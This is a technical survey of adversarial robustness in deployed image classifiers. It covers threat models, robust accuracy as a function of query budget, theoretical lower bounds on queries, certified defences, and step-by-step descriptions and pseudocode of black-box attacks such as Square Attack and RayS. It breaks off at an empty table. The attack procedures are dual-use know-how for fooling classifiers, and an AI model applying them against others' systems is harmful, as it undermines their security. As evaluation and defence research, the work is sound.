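# How long adversarial robustness lasts against query-based and transfer attacks on deployed models

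## What it means for robustness to last against an attacker without gradients

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, normally the one with the highest score in a list of candidates. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that are fixed during training. An attacker can often make such a network err by changing the picture in ways too slight for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and adversarial robustness is a model's ability to label such pictures correctly.

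A perturbation budget specifies how slight a change to an input must be. A colour photograph of a dog, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for each pixel, so it is a list of 150,528 whole numbers. Under a budget of ε = 4/255 in the maximum norm, the attacker may change every number by up to 4, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The budget is written as a fraction because researchers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. The maximum norm measures the largest change to any single number, while the Euclidean norm, also common, combines the changes across the whole picture. If the model gives any picture within this limit a label other than "dog", an adversarial example exists. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) admit that limits of this sort match real threats badly, but argue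 that a model which fails within a small limit will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

The box holds up to 9^150,528 pictures, too many to check, so attackers search it instead. The most efficient searches follow the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each of a picture's 150,528 numbers raises the model's error. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so an attacker without them has to search some other way. Anyone who deploys a model needs to know how long a good test result holds against that attacker.

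### What the attacker can see

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the weights and knows how any defence works. A score-based attacker can only send inputs and read back probabilities, but these are informative, because a drop from 0.71 to 0.70 for "dog" shows progress long before the label changes. A decision-based attacker sees only the label "dog" and learns nothing from most small changes, so they usually start from a picture the model already gets wrong and work back towards the original. A transfer attacker makes no trial queries. They use the gradients of their own surrogate model to compute an adversarial example, and rely on the target making the same mistake. Hybrid attacks combine transfer with queries, using a few of the target's answers to improve what the attacker computed on the surrogate.

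Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and added a case between full scores and bare labels, in which the service returns scores for only the top few candidates. They also noted that rate limits, price and the wish to avoid suspicion limit the number of queries in practice. A malware author may have no access at all to the scanner on a victim's machine, while an attacker who holds the model in an encrypted enclave on their own hardware can query it as often as they like without seeing its weights.

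A black-box attacker may still know the model's design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that any compelling threat model should grant the attacker at least query access and knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm. This reasoning comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the method will leak, so they keep only a replaceable key secret.

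### How models gain robustness and how researchers measure it

The main defence is adversarial training. At each training step, an attack on the current weights looks for the perturbation within ε that raises the error most, and the weights are then adjusted to classify the perturbed image correctly. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and clips the result to stay within ε of the original image. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) trained one of their networks this way, with 20 PGD steps at ε = 8/255. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and somewhat lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, Dong and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 87.3% for an adversarially trained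 network and 92.6% for an ordinary one. The strongest of their white-box attacks at ε = 8/255 reduced accuracy to 48.3% for the adversarially trained network and 0.0% for the ordinary one.

AutoAttack is the standard test of adversarial robustness. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published it in 2020 as a fixed set of three white-box attacks and one score-based attack, with no settings for the user to tune. The score-based attack, Square Attack, changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Fixing the set prevents a defence's developers from choosing the attacks used to test it, a choice that had affected earlier results. Hein and his co-authors on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, report that, in a large-scale study, AutoAttack improved on almost all earlier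 robustness evaluations.

Testing a model with attacks estimates its robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (2020) defines as the fraction of inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. An attack tries only some of those perturbations, so the accuracy measured is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified methods prove a lower bound, which is often far below the true value. For most large models, nobody knows where between these bounds the true value lies.

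### Robust accuracy as a function of the query budget

Against an attacker who pays by the query, robust accuracy is better written as a curve. Fix a model f, an attack and a perturbation budget ε, and let Q be the number of queries the attacker may spend on each input. Then, over N test inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

$$RA(Q) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and the attack does not break } x_i \text{ within } Q \text{ queries}\,\}.$$

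RA(0) is accuracy on clean inputs. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses the same stopping rule in its formal definition of a score-based attack, where the attack fails if it runs out of budget before finding an adversarial example.

Ten invented inputs illustrate the curve. The model gets input A wrong from the start. The attack succeeds on B after 40 queries, C after 150, D after 300, E after 900, F after 2,000, G after 4,500, H after 12,000 and I after 80,000. The model still gets J right after a million queries.

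| Query budget Q | 0 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA(Q) | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Two evaluations could correctly report 60% and 20% for this model at different query budgets. The budget can also change how models rank. Suppose a second classifier gets only five of the ten inputs right, but no attack ever breaks those five. It looks worse than the first model at 500 queries (50% against 60%) and much better at 5,000 (50% against 30%). Dong and colleagues found that rankings of real defences also changed with the perturbation budget and the number of attack iterations, and they urge researchers to publish whole curves. A million failed queries do not show that J is robust, because this attack may be bad at finding an adversarial example that does exist inside J's box.

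Q is a query budget per input, so it overstates robustness against an attacker who needs to flip only one of the nine correct answers and does not care which. That attacker can cycle through the inputs, querying each once per round, and will have broken B after at most 360 queries. Inputs differ this much in real tests as well. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackboxBench* that inputs far from the model's decision boundary, where its label changes, take more queries to break.

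Yatsura and colleagues measured a real curve of this kind for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common network design. They used 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the same ε = 4/255 as in the dog example. They ran the original Square Attack and their own version, in which a small learned controller picks the size and colour of each patch.

| Queries per image | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
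|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 63.4% | 59.8% | 57.2% | 52.9% | 48.6% |
| Learned version | 63.4% | 52.5% | 50.8% | 48.0% | 45.8% |

Neither curve has levelled off at 5,000 queries. The same table lists the model's robust accuracy as 27.6% without giving a query budget. That figure presumably comes from white-box testing, since it is 18 points below the lowest accuracy the query attacks reached. An undefended ResNet-50 did far worse, though with a perturbation limit about three times as large (ε = 0.05). Its robust accuracy was 8.8% after 500 queries of the original attack and 0% after 5,000. A targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong label, still failed on 34.4% of all the test images at 5,000 queries, even though the undefended model had no robust accuracy left against an attack that could produce any wrong label.

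A small Q can also mislead by weakening the attack. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) describes a decision-based attack on models that read power-grid data. At about 600 queries per point, the attack overstated the models' robustness, and on many rows random noise caused errors with smaller perturbations than the attack found. Raising the budget to as many as about 10,900 queries reduced the median perturbation the attack needed on rows labelled as power-system attacks by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.5, depending on the model.

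ε deserves the same treatment as Q. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting robust accuracy against the size of the allowed perturbation, for much the same reason that a single Q is uninformative. A complete description would be a surface over both budgets. Published work mostly offers a few points on it.

### Why the best white-box attacker is never the weaker one

An attacker who has the weights can run the model on their own machine, with no fees or query limits. They can use any score-based, decision-based or transfer attack, as well as attacks that need gradients. The best possible white-box attack therefore breaks every input that any black-box attack breaks, and the robust accuracy it leaves is a lower bound on RA(Q) for any query attack and any Q.

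This holds for the best white-box attack, but the one actually run may be poor. If a black-box attack leaves a lower accuracy than a white-box test did, the white-box test missed adversarial examples that were within the allowed perturbations. Carlini and colleagues treat such a result as a warning, often of gradient masking, in which the defence's gradients mislead the search while adversarial examples remain close by. They advise checking input by input, since an average can hide the cases where only the black-box attack succeeded.

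Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, at ε = 8/255, include both situations. The table shows accuracy under the strongest attack of each type. The score-based attacks could use up to 20,000 queries per image.

| Model | Clean | White-box | Score-based | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.3% | 48.3% | 48.6% | 70.0% |
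| TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 84.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| RSE (random noise inside the network) | 86.1% | 23.5% | 48.6% | 59.8% |
| ADP (an ensemble trained to disagree) | 94.1% | 12.2% | 2.4% | 70.4% |

An attacker who saw only scores reduced ADP's robust accuracy to 2.4%, compared with 12.2% in the white-box test, so the white-box test overstated ADP's robustness by at least 9.8 points. The query attack also beat the white-box attacks on TRADES, but by only one point, which may only mean that the white-box attacks stopped a little early. With PGD training, 20,000 queries lowered accuracy almost as far as the white-box attacks did.

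The transfer column is the most likely to mislead. In that column, the undefended network looks as robust as the adversarially trained one, although either of the other two attackers breaks the undefended network completely. The transfer attacks were weak because they were computed on surrogates that did not closely resemble the undefended network.

### Three senses of "lasting"

A claim that a model's robustness lasts can mean that the model stays robust as an attacker makes more queries, as attackers try other methods, or as years pass. A model's robustness may last in one of these senses but not in another.

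Durability over queries is how slowly RA(Q) falls as Q grows and the attack stays the same. The evidence includes theoretical work on how many queries an attacker must need and laboratory tests of query-based attacks. It also includes experiments with defences that monitor queries, which are designed to block the attacker while RA(Q) is still high. Studies of repeated attempts against deployed language models are relevant too, with Q counting attempts instead of queries.

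Researchers disagree about how much this kind of durability matters. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner hold that a model that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. That seems right for attackers working on their own computers, but less obviously so for those who pay for every query to a service that may close their account, because a tenfold difference can decide whether they attack. Q should stay in the definition because of the limits that Suya and colleagues describe.

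Durability over methods is how well robustness holds up when the attacker changes the algorithm or the surrogate but the model and ε stay the same. In the ResNet-50 test above, the learned attack needed a fifth as many queries as the original to do the same damage (500 instead of 2,500). Transfer tests with different surrogates also provide evidence of this durability, as do re-tests of published defences using attacks designed for each one. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, describes a competition that tested defences against query-limited, decision-based attacks that did not exist when the defences were proposed.

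Durability over calendar time is the hardest kind to observe, because it requires a model that stays unchanged for years while people keep attacking it. *MNIST challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) provides one such model, a classifier of handwritten digits. The organisers trained the network adversarially, kept its weights secret and invited transfer attacks at ε = 0.3. Between June and September 2017, the best of these attacks lowered its accuracy from 96.08% to 92.76%. Results depended heavily on the surrogate, with accuracy at 97.79% after PGD on a single adversarially trained copy of the network and 93.54% after PGD on three such copies. The organisers released the weights in October, and by early November a white-box attack had lowered accuracy to 89.62%. Accuracy then fell slowly, to 88.00% in the last record, from August 2021.

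Square Attack, which uses no gradients, joined the same list in January 2020 with 88.25%, lower than the 2017 white-box figure. The organisers had set no query limit, and *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) gives the attack's budget as 50 restarts of 20,000 queries, or a million queries per image. A white-box entry from early 2019 already stood at 88.06%, so white-box attacks were still stronger, but only because they had improved since 2017.

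The digit network is a favourable case because it had small pictures, a simple task and the strongest training method of its day. Re-tests of published defences years later extend this kind of evidence to models without those advantages. Tests on live services are more relevant to operators, but it is harder to tell from them how long robustness lasts, because the operator may have retrained the model or changed its filters between tests.

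## Theory: how many queries an attacker needs

How slowly RA(Q) falls depends on how much an attacker learns from each answer. An attacker who sees scores can use them to measure the gradient that they cannot compute. They raise one of the picture's numbers by a small step h, send the new picture, and see how much the loss L changes. (The loss measures the model's error and grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks.) Dividing the change by h gives the slope along that number. The same works for any direction v in which the attacker moves the picture:

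$$\frac{L(x + hv) - L(x)}{h} \approx \langle \nabla L(x), v \rangle.$$

This method, called finite differences, takes d + 1 queries for a picture of d numbers, one for each number and one for the unchanged picture. The dog photograph has 150,528 numbers, so it would take 150,529 queries. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives a figure of 268,204 for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with slightly larger inputs. A two-sided estimate, which compares a step forward with a step back along each number, would take 301,056 queries for the dog photograph. PGD needs a new gradient at every step, so 20 steps with two-sided estimates would take about six million queries per picture.

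The extra queries make the two-sided estimate more accurate. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error of one-sided and two-sided estimates for a function whose values contain some noise. The estimate is poor if the step h is large, because the slope changes along the way, or if h is tiny, because dividing by h magnifies the noise. Halving h halves the bound on the error from the changing slope in a one-sided estimate and quarters it in a two-sided one, but doubles the bound on the error from noise in both. A service that rounds its scores adds noise of this kind. At the best step size, the one-sided error bound grows with the square root of the noise, so rounding to two decimals instead of four makes the noise a hundred times larger and the bound ten times larger.

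### Random directions and smaller search spaces

An attack can succeed with a very inaccurate estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's coordinates and set the other signs at random, so about 60% of the signs were correct. After one step of size ε = 0.05 along these signs, the classifier was wrong on more than 60% of the photographs.

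Attackers use this tolerance by measuring slopes along a few random directions instead of along every coordinate. They add up the directions, weighting each by its slope. If the k directions are at right angles to one another, the sum has a typical cosine of √(k/d) with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For the dog photograph:

| Random directions (k) | One-sided queries | Typical cosine with the gradient |
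|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.026 |
| 1,505 | 1,506 | 0.10 |
| 37,632 | 37,633 | 0.50 |
| 150,528 | 150,529 | 1.00 |

Whether it is worth accepting a cosine of 0.10 to use only 1% of the queries depends on what the attacker does with the estimate. Berahas and colleagues think it generally isn't. They asked how many directions are enough to keep the error within θ times the gradient's length. Finite differences need d, if the noise is low enough. For independent random directions drawn from a normal distribution, their formula gives about 217 million for the dog photograph, with θ = 0.5 and a 10% chance of failure. That may be far more than necessary, but they also show that the necessary number grows in proportion to d, and in their simulations random directions needed significantly more samples than finite differences. Using a single random direction per step doesn't avoid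 the need for many queries, because the steps then have to be about d times smaller and the search needs about d times as many steps.

Attacking an image classifier is easier than optimizing an arbitrary smooth function, because the attacker can stop as soon as the label changes and knows something about the gradient in advance. Ilyas and colleagues proved that the random-direction method then in use came close to the least-squares estimate, which is the best possible without prior knowledge of the gradient. Reducing queries further therefore required such knowledge, and they found two sources of it. Gradients at successive steps of an attack typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the previous estimate is a good starting point for the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so an attacker can change a whole tile of pixels together.

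Grouping pixels into 8 × 8 tiles reduces the dog photograph from 150,528 numbers to 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352, so a two-sided estimate takes 4,704 queries instead of 301,056. However, the estimate misses any variation in the gradient within a tile. Ilyas and colleagues' attack, which used both kinds of prior knowledge, needed two to four times fewer queries than its predecessor.

Savings like these show that a small number of queries can be enough. Showing that an attacker needs many requires ruling out every possible attack, including those nobody has invented.

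### A lower bound for every attacker

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) makes such a proof possible by defining the query complexity of a learning algorithm for a given two-class task and perturbation budget ε. An attacker who knew the trained classifier completely could make it err on some maximum share of inputs, equal to one minus its robust accuracy. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker reaches at least half of that maximum, with probability at least 0.99 over the random choice of training set.

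Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of inputs, the true label of every input, and the learning algorithm. The attacker does not know the training sample, which plays the role of a cryptographic key, or any random numbers used in training. The definition depends on this secrecy because an attacker who knew the sample and a deterministic algorithm could train an identical classifier and would need no queries.

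Each query returns one of two labels. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a perturbation rule, which maps every possible input to a perturbed version within ε. This resembles using queries to train a surrogate and then attacking with the surrogate alone. The query count covers the whole attack, whereas Q in RA(Q) is a budget per input.

The central theorem turns the secrecy of the sample into a number of queries. Let s be the largest share of possible trained classifiers on which any single rule succeeds, and let κ be the attacker's permitted chance of failure. Then

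$$\text{query complexity} \;\ge\; \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{s}.$$

Głuch and Urbanke's bound can be proved by drawing the attacker's strategy as a tree. The first query is at the root, and each of its two possible answers leads to a branch with the next query. Every path ends in a perturbation rule. With q queries the tree has at most 2^q ends, so the attacker has at most 2^q rules to choose from, however they pick the queries. Each rule works on at most a share s of the classifiers, so together the rules work on at most a share 2^q × s. The published proof uses entropy, but this counting gives the same bound.

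Suppose no rule works on more than one in 2^20 (1,048,576) of the classifiers that training could have produced. After 10 binary answers, the attacker can choose among 1,024 rules, which together work on at most 0.1% of the classifiers. After 19 answers, the available rules work on at most half. The attacker therefore needs at least 20 answers to succeed 99% of the time.

Because the bound is logarithmic, it is hard to guarantee that an attacker will need many queries. To guarantee a million, an operator would need a training process so unpredictable that no rule worked on more than one classifier in 2^1,000,000. Returning scores weakens the bound further. If the service returned a probability rounded to two decimals, each query would have 101 possible answers instead of 2, and the same counting would guarantee 4 queries instead of 20.

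### Nearest neighbours and quadratic networks

Applying the theorem requires knowing how unpredictable the classifier's errors are. Głuch and Urbanke worked this out for two simple learning methods on artificial data.

The first method, nearest neighbour, gives each new point the label of the closest training point. The inputs lie on two parallel lines of length m, one for each class, a distance z apart. Training uses about 2m random points, and the attacker may move an input by z/10. An input is vulnerable only near an unusually long gap between training points on its own line, at least 1.8z wide, where the closest training point to the moved input can belong to the other class. The gaps fall at random, and finding one gives almost no information about where the next is, so the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to m. The theorem covers attackers who must reach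 a fraction 1 − λ of the maximum error, where λ depends on z, so it is weaker than a bound for attackers who need only half.

On the same data, a method that separates the classes with a straight line is much easier to attack. An attacker can find two points on the line by binary search, which reveals the whole boundary, and the number of queries needed doesn't depend on m. But given enough data, a support vector machine, which places its line as far as possible from both classes, would have no adversarial examples within z/10, so its query complexity would be zero. High query complexity is therefore useful only for a model that is vulnerable.

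The second method is a small neural network whose hidden units square their inputs. It has to separate two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and it learns an ellipsoidal boundary. The task looks the same from every direction, so the attacker cannot guess in advance which way the ellipsoid is stretched.

Głuch and Urbanke proved that an attacker needs at least on the order of d queries in a simplified version, in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap covering 1% of a sphere. This bound applies only to attackers who must get close to the maximum error. They conjecture that the real network, whose errors form a more complicated shape, is at least as hard to attack. They also describe an attack on the single cap that reaches half the maximum error with on the order of d queries. The attacker queries random points on both spheres, averages those that the classifier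 gets wrong to find the direction of the cap, and then pushes every input in that direction. For the real network, they expect about d² queries to suffice, because describing an ellipsoid takes about d² numbers.

Another of their theorems connects robustness with ordinary accuracy. Suppose a classifier has error rate δ, and an attacker with full knowledge of it could raise the error to η. Suppose also that each point within the attack's reach has a probability of at most Cδ of being misclassified, over the choice of training set. The query complexity is then at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)). Głuch and Urbanke cite experiments in 500 dimensions where a quadratic network had an estimated error rate of 10^−20, yet perturbations of about 0.18 could raise it to one half. With the most favourable value, C = 1, the lower bound for that network is 64 queries. For a classifier with an error rate of 1% that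 is vulnerable on every input, it is 6.

### What the bounds leave open for trained networks

Nobody can compute s for a network like the ResNet-50 of the earlier example, because that would require knowing the outcome of every possible training run and searching every perturbation rule. But finding one rule that works on many training runs is enough to show that s is large, and transfer attacks are attempts to find such rules. A rule that succeeded on one run in ten would limit the theorem's guarantee to 4 queries, and a rule that succeeded on 99% of runs would reduce it to zero.

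The MNIST challenge suggests that cases of zero query complexity sometimes exist. The transfer attack from three copies caused errors on 6.46% of the digits, more than half of the 12.00% that the best attack reached once the weights were public. This isn't quite a case of zero query complexity, because the challenge tested a single network, the true maximum may be above 12%, and anyone could train a copy on the public MNIST training set, whereas the definition assumes that the training set is secret. However, real attackers often have similar advantages when a deployed model is based on public data or a published network.

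The total count is also a poor guide to how many queries it takes to attack a single input. On the two parallel lines, order m queries for about 2m training points is a constant number per stretch of line, and an attacker who cares about one input can probe only the area around it. So even when the bound grows with the size of the training set, RA(Q) can collapse after a handful of queries per input.

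An operator could try to make the classifier less predictable by adding randomness. Głuch and Urbanke give a way to do this for any accurate two-class classifier while at most doubling its error rate. The number of queries it guarantees an attacker will need falls quickly as the dimension and the perturbation grow. In 150,528 dimensions, a guarantee of order 100 queries would apply only to perturbations about 38,800 times smaller than the distance between the classes, up to a constant factor. Preventing attacks that small would have little practical value for photographs.

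### Attackers who must find every adversarial example

In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) study an attacker who receives n inputs and must return an adversarial example for every input that has one. The attacker knows which family the classifier belongs to but not which member it is, and the query count must hold for every member and every set of inputs. They call the attacker efficient if the count grows in proportion to n, or a fixed number of queries per input. This is closer to Q than Głuch and Urbanke's total is, but the attacker may not miss anything, whereas Głuch and Urbanke's can miss half.

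The number of queries an attacker needs to never miss a vulnerable input depends heavily on the shape of the allowed perturbations. For classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, five queries are enough if the perturbations form a diamond around the input: one at the centre and one at each corner. Any line that cuts the diamond either separates a corner from the centre or passes through a corner. If the perturbations form a disc, no finite number of queries is enough, because a line can always cut off a sliver of the disc that contains none of the queried points.

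A little tolerance removes this difficulty. Suppose a tester may report an input as vulnerable even when its only adversarial examples lie outside the disc, up to 1% beyond its radius. A regular polygon with 23 corners fits between the two circles, so 24 queries are enough. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01% raises the number of corners to 223. But tolerance does not help with every family of classifiers. Ashtiani and colleagues give the example of classifiers that assign one label to a single point and the other label to the rest of the plane. If that point lies inside the disc, the input has an adversarial example, but no finite search is sure to find it. Failed queries, like those on input J in the earlier example, can prove robustness only if we also make an assumption about how the classifier behaves between the queried points.

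They also prove that if an efficient attacker can find every adversarial example while querying only allowed perturbations, then learning a robust classifier takes few training examples. The theorem assumes that the classifier family contains a perfectly robust classifier and satisfies a technical condition on how far training data can be compressed. In the proof, the learner adds the attacker's queries to the training set. If a classifier labels all of these points correctly, the attacker can't find an adversarial example, so robust learning becomes ordinary learning on a set that is larger by a constant factor.

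The theorem also implies that where robust learning needs a great deal of data, no efficient attacker can succeed every time. This is encouraging for defenders, but the theorem does not rule out an attacker who finds adversarial examples for nine inputs in ten with few queries, and such an attacker would worry any operator.

### A guarantee that more queries cannot weaken

A certificate proves that an input has no adversarial example within some distance, so no number of queries will find one there. Randomized smoothing can produce certificates for large networks. The operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value and runs an ordinary classifier on the noisy image. They repeat this many times with fresh noise and return the most common label.

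Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard form of the guarantee in 2019. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier returns the winning label on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote cannot change for any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. If the operator knows only p_A, they can assume that all other votes go to the runner-up, and the formula becomes R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, for example, R = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

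The formula follows from the overlap between the clouds of noisy pictures before and after an attacker moves the original picture by a distance r. If r is small compared with σ, the two clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and the winning label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than R. In the example, a move of 1.0 could reduce the share from 99% to 63%, so the label would still win.

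No adversarial example exists within R, so more queries, access to the weights, or a better future algorithm cannot help the attacker find one. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly with a radius of at least ε, and RA(Q) can never fall below it, however large Q is. The guarantee also avoids the problem of the single misclassified point, because random noise has zero probability of landing exactly on that point and so the point doesn't affect the vote.

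The radii are small, however, compared with the perturbations most tests allow. The dog photograph had ε = 4/255 in the maximum norm. Changing all 150,528 numbers by that amount produces a Euclidean perturbation of 6.09, more than five times the example's radius of 1.16. That radius covers a uniform change of only 0.76/255, less than one brightness level. A certificate in one norm can guarantee almost nothing in another, and it doesn't cover a rotation or sticker that exceeds the radius.

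More noise increases the radius for a given p_A, but it also makes pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. Sampling also limits the radius, because the operator has to estimate p_A from a finite number of noisy copies and accept a small chance that the estimate is too high. If all of 100,000 copies receive the same label and the operator accepts a failure probability of 0.1%, p_A can be taken to be at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. A million copies with the same label raise this only to 4.35σ. Covering the dog photograph's whole budget with 100,000 copies would require a σ of at least 1.6 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that much noise would hide the dog.

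Sampling also makes the number of queries matter again, though only slightly. The guarantee describes an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, but a deployed system uses perhaps a few hundred. Near the edge of the radius, the winning label may have barely more than half of the ideal vote. An attacker who sends the same picture repeatedly will then sometimes get the wrong label by chance, unless the system declines to answer when the vote is close.

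## Laboratory tests of query-based attacks

Because theory guarantees so few queries for trained networks, most of what researchers know about RA(Q) comes from running attacks. Zheng and colleagues describe almost all query-based attacks as the same loop. The attacker picks a starting picture, queries the model, uses the answer to propose a change, checks whether the change is acceptable, and repeats. Attacks differ mainly in what information they take from each answer and how they propose the next change.

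An attacker who sees scores usually tracks the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If the model gives the dog photograph 0.71 for "dog" and 0.12 for "wolf", the margin is 0.59. The attacker starts at or near the original photograph, stays within ε, and succeeds once the margin drops below zero. An attacker who sees only labels cannot track the margin, so they start from a picture that the model already gets wrong and move it toward the original.

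### Estimating the gradient from scores

ZOO (zeroth-order optimization), which Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues published in 2017, applies finite differences to one number at a time. It picks a random pixel value, queries the model with that value slightly raised and slightly lowered, and moves the value in whichever direction increases the model's error. Each update takes two queries and changes one of the dog photograph's 150,528 numbers. To save queries, ZOO can search for a perturbation with fewer pixels and enlarge it to the size of the picture.

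NES (natural evolution strategies) changes all the numbers at once. Ilyas, Engstrom, Athalye and Lin turned this older optimization method into an attack in 2018. At step t, the attacker draws n random directions u₁, …, uₙ from a normal distribution and queries the model on both sides of the current picture x_t:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x_t+\sigma u_i)-L(x_t-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big).$$

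Here L is the loss, σ sets how far the test pictures lie from x_t, and η is the step size. Π_ε clips every pixel value to within ε of the original and to the valid range. This is a PGD step with an estimate in place of the true gradient. With n = 25 directions, each step takes 50 queries, so 1,000 queries allow 20 steps. The estimate has a typical cosine of only about 0.013 with the true gradient, by the formula in the previous section.

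Zheng and colleagues drew the paths that NES and PGD took against the same ResNet-50. The NES path was a smooth curve that approached the adversarial region gradually. The PGD path looped and crossed itself, especially near the decision boundary, where PGD kept correcting its course. They concluded that PGD is more accurate near the boundary because it has the exact gradient. The drawings reduce a very large number of dimensions to two, so the shapes of the paths are only suggestive.

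### Random search with squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient altogether. In the maximum norm, their attack works as follows.

1. Give every column of pixels, in each colour, a random perturbation of +ε or −ε, which puts faint vertical stripes on the picture. Query the model.
2. Take the current side length from a schedule and choose a random position for a square of that size.
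3. Within the square, set the perturbation of each colour to +ε or −ε at random.
4. Query the model with the new picture. Keep the change if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
5. Return to step 2 until the label changes or the query budget runs out.

Each round uses one query. Every number stays exactly ε above or below its original value, except where it is clipped at black or white. The attack therefore searches only the 2^150,528 corners of the dog photograph's box, out of the 9^150,528 pictures it contains. It uses squares because convolutional networks process an image through small local filters.

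*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains that the squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If the first square covers 80% of the dog photograph, it is 200 pixels wide, and the last squares in the standard code are 9 pixels wide. The code can scale the schedule to fit the planned number of queries. An attack planned for 1,000 queries reaches 9-pixel squares after 800, while one planned for 5,000 is still using 35-pixel squares after 1,000. RA(1,000) taken from a 5,000-query run may therefore make the model look more robust than a run planned for 1,000 queries would.

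Square Attack only compares scores, without using gradients, so gradient masking does not hinder it. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it beat gradient-based white-box attacks on some standard benchmarks, which means that those white-box attacks were weak.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, is a random walk. It starts from an image the model misclassifies, such as random noise. Each proposal combines a random sideways move, which keeps the distance from the original image constant, with a small move towards the original. The attack keeps the proposal if the label is still wrong, and takes smaller steps when too many proposals fail. Progress is slow because each query reveals only whether the model mislabels one random proposal.

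HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, gets more out of each label by working right at the decision boundary, where a small random move has a good chance of changing the label. Each round begins with a binary search between the original and the current adversarial picture, which finds a point x_t at the boundary. The attack then queries B slightly perturbed copies of x_t and, in the simplest form of the method, computes

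$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

where φ is +1 if the model gets the copy wrong and −1 if it gets it right. The vector v points roughly away from the boundary and into the region of wrong labels. The attack jumps along v, shortening the jump until the model gets the new picture wrong, and starts the next round from there.

RayS, by Jinghui Chen and Gu (2020), is designed for the maximum norm. It assigns each pixel value a sign, +1 or −1, and measures how far the image has to move in the direction those signs define before the label changes.

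```
d = a sign for every number, all +1 at first
r = distance along d at which the label becomes wrong
for blocks of shrinking size (whole picture, halves, quarters, ...):
    for each block:
        d' = d with the signs in this block flipped
        query the model with x + r·d'
        if the label is wrong:
            d = d'
            r = the shorter distance that a binary search finds along d'
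        if r ≤ ε: stop, the attack has succeeded
```

Suppose the label currently changes at a distance of 12/255. RayS flips a block of signs and tests the new pattern at 12/255 with a single query. If the model still outputs "dog", the flip did not help. If the label is wrong, a few more queries may show that the new pattern already changes it at 10/255. To succeed at ε = 4/255, the attack has to bring the distance down to 4/255. Most flips fail, so using only one query on each failure saves many queries.

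### From a million queries to a few hundred

The number of queries used in published attacks on ImageNet classifiers has fallen steeply since the first attacks of this kind. None of the targets in this table had a defence.

| Attack | Answers used | Target | Norm and ε | Goal | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
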